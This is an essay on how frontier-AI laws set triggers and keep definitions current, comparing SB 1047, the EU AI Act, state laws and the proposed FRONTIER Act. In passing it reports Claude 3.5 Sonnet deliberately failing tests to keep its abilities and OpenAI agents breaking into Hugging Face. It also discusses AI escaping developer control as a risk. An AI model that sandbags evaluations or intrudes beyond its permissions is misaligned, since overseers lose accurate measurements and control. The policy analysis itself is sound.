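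Newsom objected that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. Three months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which roughly matched leading American models in DeepSeek's own tests. DeepSeek's technical report put the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed $2 an hour. By a standard estimate, the training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the bill's threshold. Like the bill, American export limits relied on a proxy, and DeepSeek used H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with those limits.

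The reported cost covers only the final training run, and DeepSeek's report explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. A small group with $6 million could not have produced V3 from scratch. But SB 1047 counted the cost of the computation used to train a model, so its test would have used roughly the reported figure.

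The American models that V3 matched were probably also below 10^26 operations, because the bill's threshold was meant for the next generation. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, used several times that amount. V3 therefore does not show that the bill would have missed the most dangerous models of its day. The greater problem would have come later, as training costs fell. Stanford's AI Index estimated that the computation for GPT-4 cost $78 million, and 21 months after GPT-4's release, DeepSeek trained a better model for about a fourteenth of that. If costs fell as far again, someone could match a $100 million model for about $7 million less than two years later.

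### How the European Union added general-purpose models

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and imposed strict duties on others, such as screening job applicants. This approach fit language models poorly, because a model that can screen applicants, write poems and explain chemistry has no single intended use. ChatGPT made the problem obvious, and legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models before they passed the Act in 2024.

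Under the final law, every developer of such a model must document it and publish a summary of its training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

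A developer can try to show that a model above the threshold poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists, based on factors such as the model's abilities and number of users. V3 was at about a third of the threshold, so the presumption did not apply to it, but the Commission could still have designated it. SB 1047 required a model to meet both of its tests, so the bill would have missed a dangerous model if either proxy failed. The EU's approach gives officials a second chance to catch such a model, but it leaves companies with less certainty.

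The Act also divides the power to change the rules.

| Part of the AI Act | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| Computation threshold and other criteria for systemic risk | Commission |
| High-risk uses within the areas that the Act lists, such as employment | Commission |
| New areas of high-risk use | Parliament and Council |
| Banned practices | Parliament and Council |
| Main duties of developers of general-purpose models | Parliament and Council |

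The Commission makes its changes through delegated acts. Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, normally has three months to block one, and either can withdraw the Commission's power. The Commission could therefore lower the threshold to 10^24 within months. But if a new danger required a duty to pause training, legislators would have to amend the Act, which took them more than three years to pass.

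### Computation, money, ability or incidents

Legislators have tried or proposed four main kinds of trigger for rules on advanced AI.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | very large training runs, before release | efficient models and small specialized ones | quickly, as methods and chips improve |
| Revenue or spending | companies that can afford to comply | well-funded laboratories with little revenue | more slowly, with inflation and the growth of the industry |
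| Measured ability | dangerous models of any size | abilities that testers overlook or a model conceals | fairly well, if officials replace outdated tests |
| Observed incidents | failures that have happened | the first disaster, and anything nobody notices | well, but the rule applies only after harm or a near miss |

A rule based on training computation can apply before a dangerous model exists, because developers know before training starts roughly how much computation they will use. But Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations now would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years. Cheaper chips also let more companies cross a fixed threshold with models that are no longer unusual. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models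 above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Winter and Bullock therefore expect any fixed threshold to cover both too much and too little.

Regulators can set different thresholds for different kinds of model. Biden's 2023 executive order generally required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set the threshold at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a much smaller model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen.

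Financial triggers are meant to spare small companies. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which would have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, also counts spending. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, argues that this focuses the bill on the few companies with the most powerful models (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

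Spending is a better sign of technical ambition than revenue, but the bill's stricter duties apply only to companies with enough of both. Safe Superintelligence, a startup founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. A company like that could meet the spending threshold and still avoid those duties because it had no revenue.

A trigger based on ability comes closest to what legislators care about. In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, the legal scholar Kolt (2024) points out that larger models and datasets can produce qualitatively new abilities without warning, which is a reason to test what a model can do rather than infer it from size. But nobody can test a model until it exists, and by then it may already be able to do damage inside the developer's laboratory. Incidents provide the firmest evidence, but a law triggered only by incidents would take effect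 too late to prevent irreversible harm.

Legislators can combine triggers, using each for the purpose it suits. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, recommended in 2024 that regulators use computation only as a first filter to identify models that need closer scrutiny. Under this approach, a badly chosen threshold can lead to an unnecessary test or a missed one, but it doesn't determine whether a company can release its model.

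### Three state laws and the FRONTIER Act

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 closely resemble one another. New York's legislature first passed a bill with a $100 million threshold like SB 1047's. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and amendments aligned it with California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states now require identical safety frameworks and define catastrophic risk the same way.

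| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | in force since January 2026 | takes effect January 2027 | mostly takes effect January 2027 | bill in committee |
| Required outside checks | none | none | yearly audit from 2028 | yearly audit, plus a review at least every six months for the largest developers |
| Who can change the definitions | legislature, after yearly advice from a state department | legislature, though a state office writes detailed rules | legislature, after advice from a state agency | Commerce Department can raise thresholds; otherwise Congress |
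| Power to stop a dangerous model | none | none | none | emergency orders |

The state laws mostly avoid predicting what future models will be able to do. Each large developer must write and publish its own framework explaining how it will recognize and respond to dangerous abilities. In Illinois, these developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and justify any material change within 30 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Akerman compares this approach to securities law, because the state requires disclosure but doesn't judge which models are acceptable.

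A framework can keep up with technology better than a statute because the company can rewrite it quickly. But the company can also set itself a lenient standard, and the Illinois auditors will check only whether it meets that standard. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had tried and failed to get audits into the earlier laws, and that the 2028 start gives people time to build the necessary expertise.

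The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further for the largest developers by having a licensed verification organization judge whether a company's framework was good enough, not just whether the company followed it. Risks would be acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweighed them. This standard will not become obsolete, because it does not rely on a proxy, but it is hard to apply. A company that expects its model to cure cancer could claim benefits large enough to outweigh almost any risk, and the verifier would have to weigh a guess about benefits against a guess about risks.

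### Abilities that nobody has seen

Several provisions describe behavior without predicting the technology behind it. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which closely follows the state laws, covers a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model could do this by helping someone make a biological weapon, by escaping its developer's control, or by doing something without meaningful human oversight that would be murder or theft if a person did it. No AI system is known to have contributed to such an incident, but a court could recognize one if it happened.

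The definition of harm could fit a system whose design nobody has thought of yet. The definition of a frontier model is much narrower, because it requires a broadly trained, general-purpose model and 10^26 operations. An unusually efficient system could do the damage the law's drafters feared and still fall outside the law.

The laws also differ on when a company must report a loss of control. New York requires a report only if the loss of control caused death or bodily injury, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, and California has the same condition. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so a company might not have to report a breach like that unless it also involved dangerous deception of the developer. The FRONTIER Act has no injury requirement and gives developers 72 hours to report, so officials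 would have a better chance of learning from near misses.

No provision of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, mentions recursive self-improvement. Large developers would have to summarize the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, and those summaries could cover some of the risk from recursive self-improvement. Trahan's revision would add specific disclosure and audit duties. Lau and colleagues describe the target as AI systems helping to build new models "with little human involvement", and Congress would have to decide how little. A threshold based on how much AI speeds up research would still be hard to apply. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, so a law that applied at a doubling of the pace could cover the company under one analysis but not another.

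A vague definition does less damage in a disclosure rule than in a ban. A company that reports unnecessarily loses some staff time, but under a ban, a disputed estimate could decide whether it may continue its research. Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would start with measurement, and the results could give a later Congress a better trigger. Representative Pat Harrigan, one of its sponsors, said the bill would give NIST "the visibility it needs" to track these abilities, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support tools for pacing automated AI development.

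### A worked if-then rule

An if-then rule takes effect only when its condition is met, so it imposes little burden if the danger never comes. Having the rule in place also means the legislature doesn't have to start drafting one during an emergency. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are a fairly complete example.

| Part of the rule | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Condition | Developing, releasing or internally using a frontier model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. |
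| Test | The Commerce Department makes a written finding and applies any relevant test methods it has published. |
| Who decides | The secretary of commerce decides, after consulting the under secretary for AI security. |
| Duty | The company suspends or restricts whatever the order specifies, or faces penalties of up to $10 million a day. |
| Exit | The order lapses unless the secretary renews it, and the secretary must lift it early if the risk ends or the company meets the criteria in the order. |

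Suppose a verifier finds that an unreleased model can disable power grids and that the developer's controls would not contain it. The verifier has 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary, who can issue a provisional order after a preliminary review of the evidence. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. If the developer waits until the tenth day, the decision may come on the fortieth. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest, so the secretary would have five days left to issue a final order, which would last 90 days. Each renewal would require a new finding based on the facts at the time.

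The rule depends heavily on the test. A test can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. Some models have also done badly on tests on purpose. In December 2024, Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately gave wrong answers to arithmetic problems after reading that a high score would lead developers to remove some of its abilities. The bill partly allows for bad tests by letting the secretary issue a provisional order without a technical assessment. Testers can also set the threshold well below the dangerous level, so that a model counts if it can do half of a dangerous task. Both precautions will cause more false alarms, and a company could lose weeks of work to each false alarm.

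Critics of regulation have reason to worry about how much power this would give one official. The secretary could overrule the under secretary's technical advice, and for up to 45 days a company could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds. A secretary could use such an order to punish a company that had annoyed the president. As safeguards, the bill requires the secretary to notify Congress within three days, publish final orders and defend them in federal court in Washington. It also makes this procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That could make government action more accountable than it was when the Trump administration suddenly imposed export controls on Anthropic's models.

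Verification organizations would be harder to hold to account. The bill protects them from lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe, unless willful misconduct led to death or serious injury. The main sanction for a verifier that carelessly approved a model would be losing its license.

### Keeping definitions up to date

Legislators can let an agency revise a definition, as the EU's AI Act does. They state what the definition is for and how far the agency may change it. The agency proposes a new version, considers public comments and issues a rule, which courts can review. In 2024, the US Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute just because it is reasonable, so Congress now has more reason to specify what an agency may change.

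The FRONTIER Act requires the under secretary to review its thresholds at least every two years and consider improvements in algorithms and hardware, but only lets the under secretary raise the thresholds. This is odd, because more efficient algorithms reduce the computation a dangerous model needs, which is a reason to lower a computation threshold. The under secretary could exempt more models as the industry grew, but would have to ask Congress before covering an efficient model like V3. Letting the agency lower the threshold too, or designate individual models as the European Commission can, would fix this.

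The bill would also be slow, since a new threshold could not take effect until at least 180 days after publication. Governments can act faster. When Nvidia redesigned its chips to comply with the export controls of October 2022, the Commerce Department issued a new rule a year later and put it into effect in less than a week, which required skipping the usual waiting period. Dickinson disputes the idea that rapid technological change calls for equally rapid lawmaking, and quick rules leave companies and the public less time to point out mistakes.

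Legislators who don't want to delegate a definition can require an agency to review it. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update its definitions, and Illinois' agency will recommend changes to SB 315, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Winter and Bullock warn that American agencies often treat such reviews as a formality. The recommendations would be harder to ignore if legislators had to vote on them by a deadline.

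Winter and Bullock also suggest stating a law's purpose in its text, so that courts can use it to interpret unclear terms. This might help a judge decide whether a new kind of system is a "foundation model". It would help much less with a numerical threshold, because a judge has little room to interpret 10^26 as 10^24.

### When a law should expire

A sunset clause, like the three-year one in the June draft of the Great American AI Act, forces the legislature to revisit a law and renew it, change it or let it expire.

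Sunsets can also end protection that most legislators want to keep. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress set up a temporary program to protect high-risk chemical plants from terrorists, and repeatedly renewed it. In July 2023, the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it again, but one senator blocked the extension and the program lapsed. The government could no longer require the plants to maintain their security plans, although nobody had shown that the danger had passed. An AI law that expired during a federal budget dispute could leave a similar gap, perhaps just as models were becoming more dangerous.

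Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act expire, but the act itself has no sunset. If the secretary did not renew an order, the restriction on the model it covered would end within a few months. The secretary could still act against another model without a new vote in Congress.
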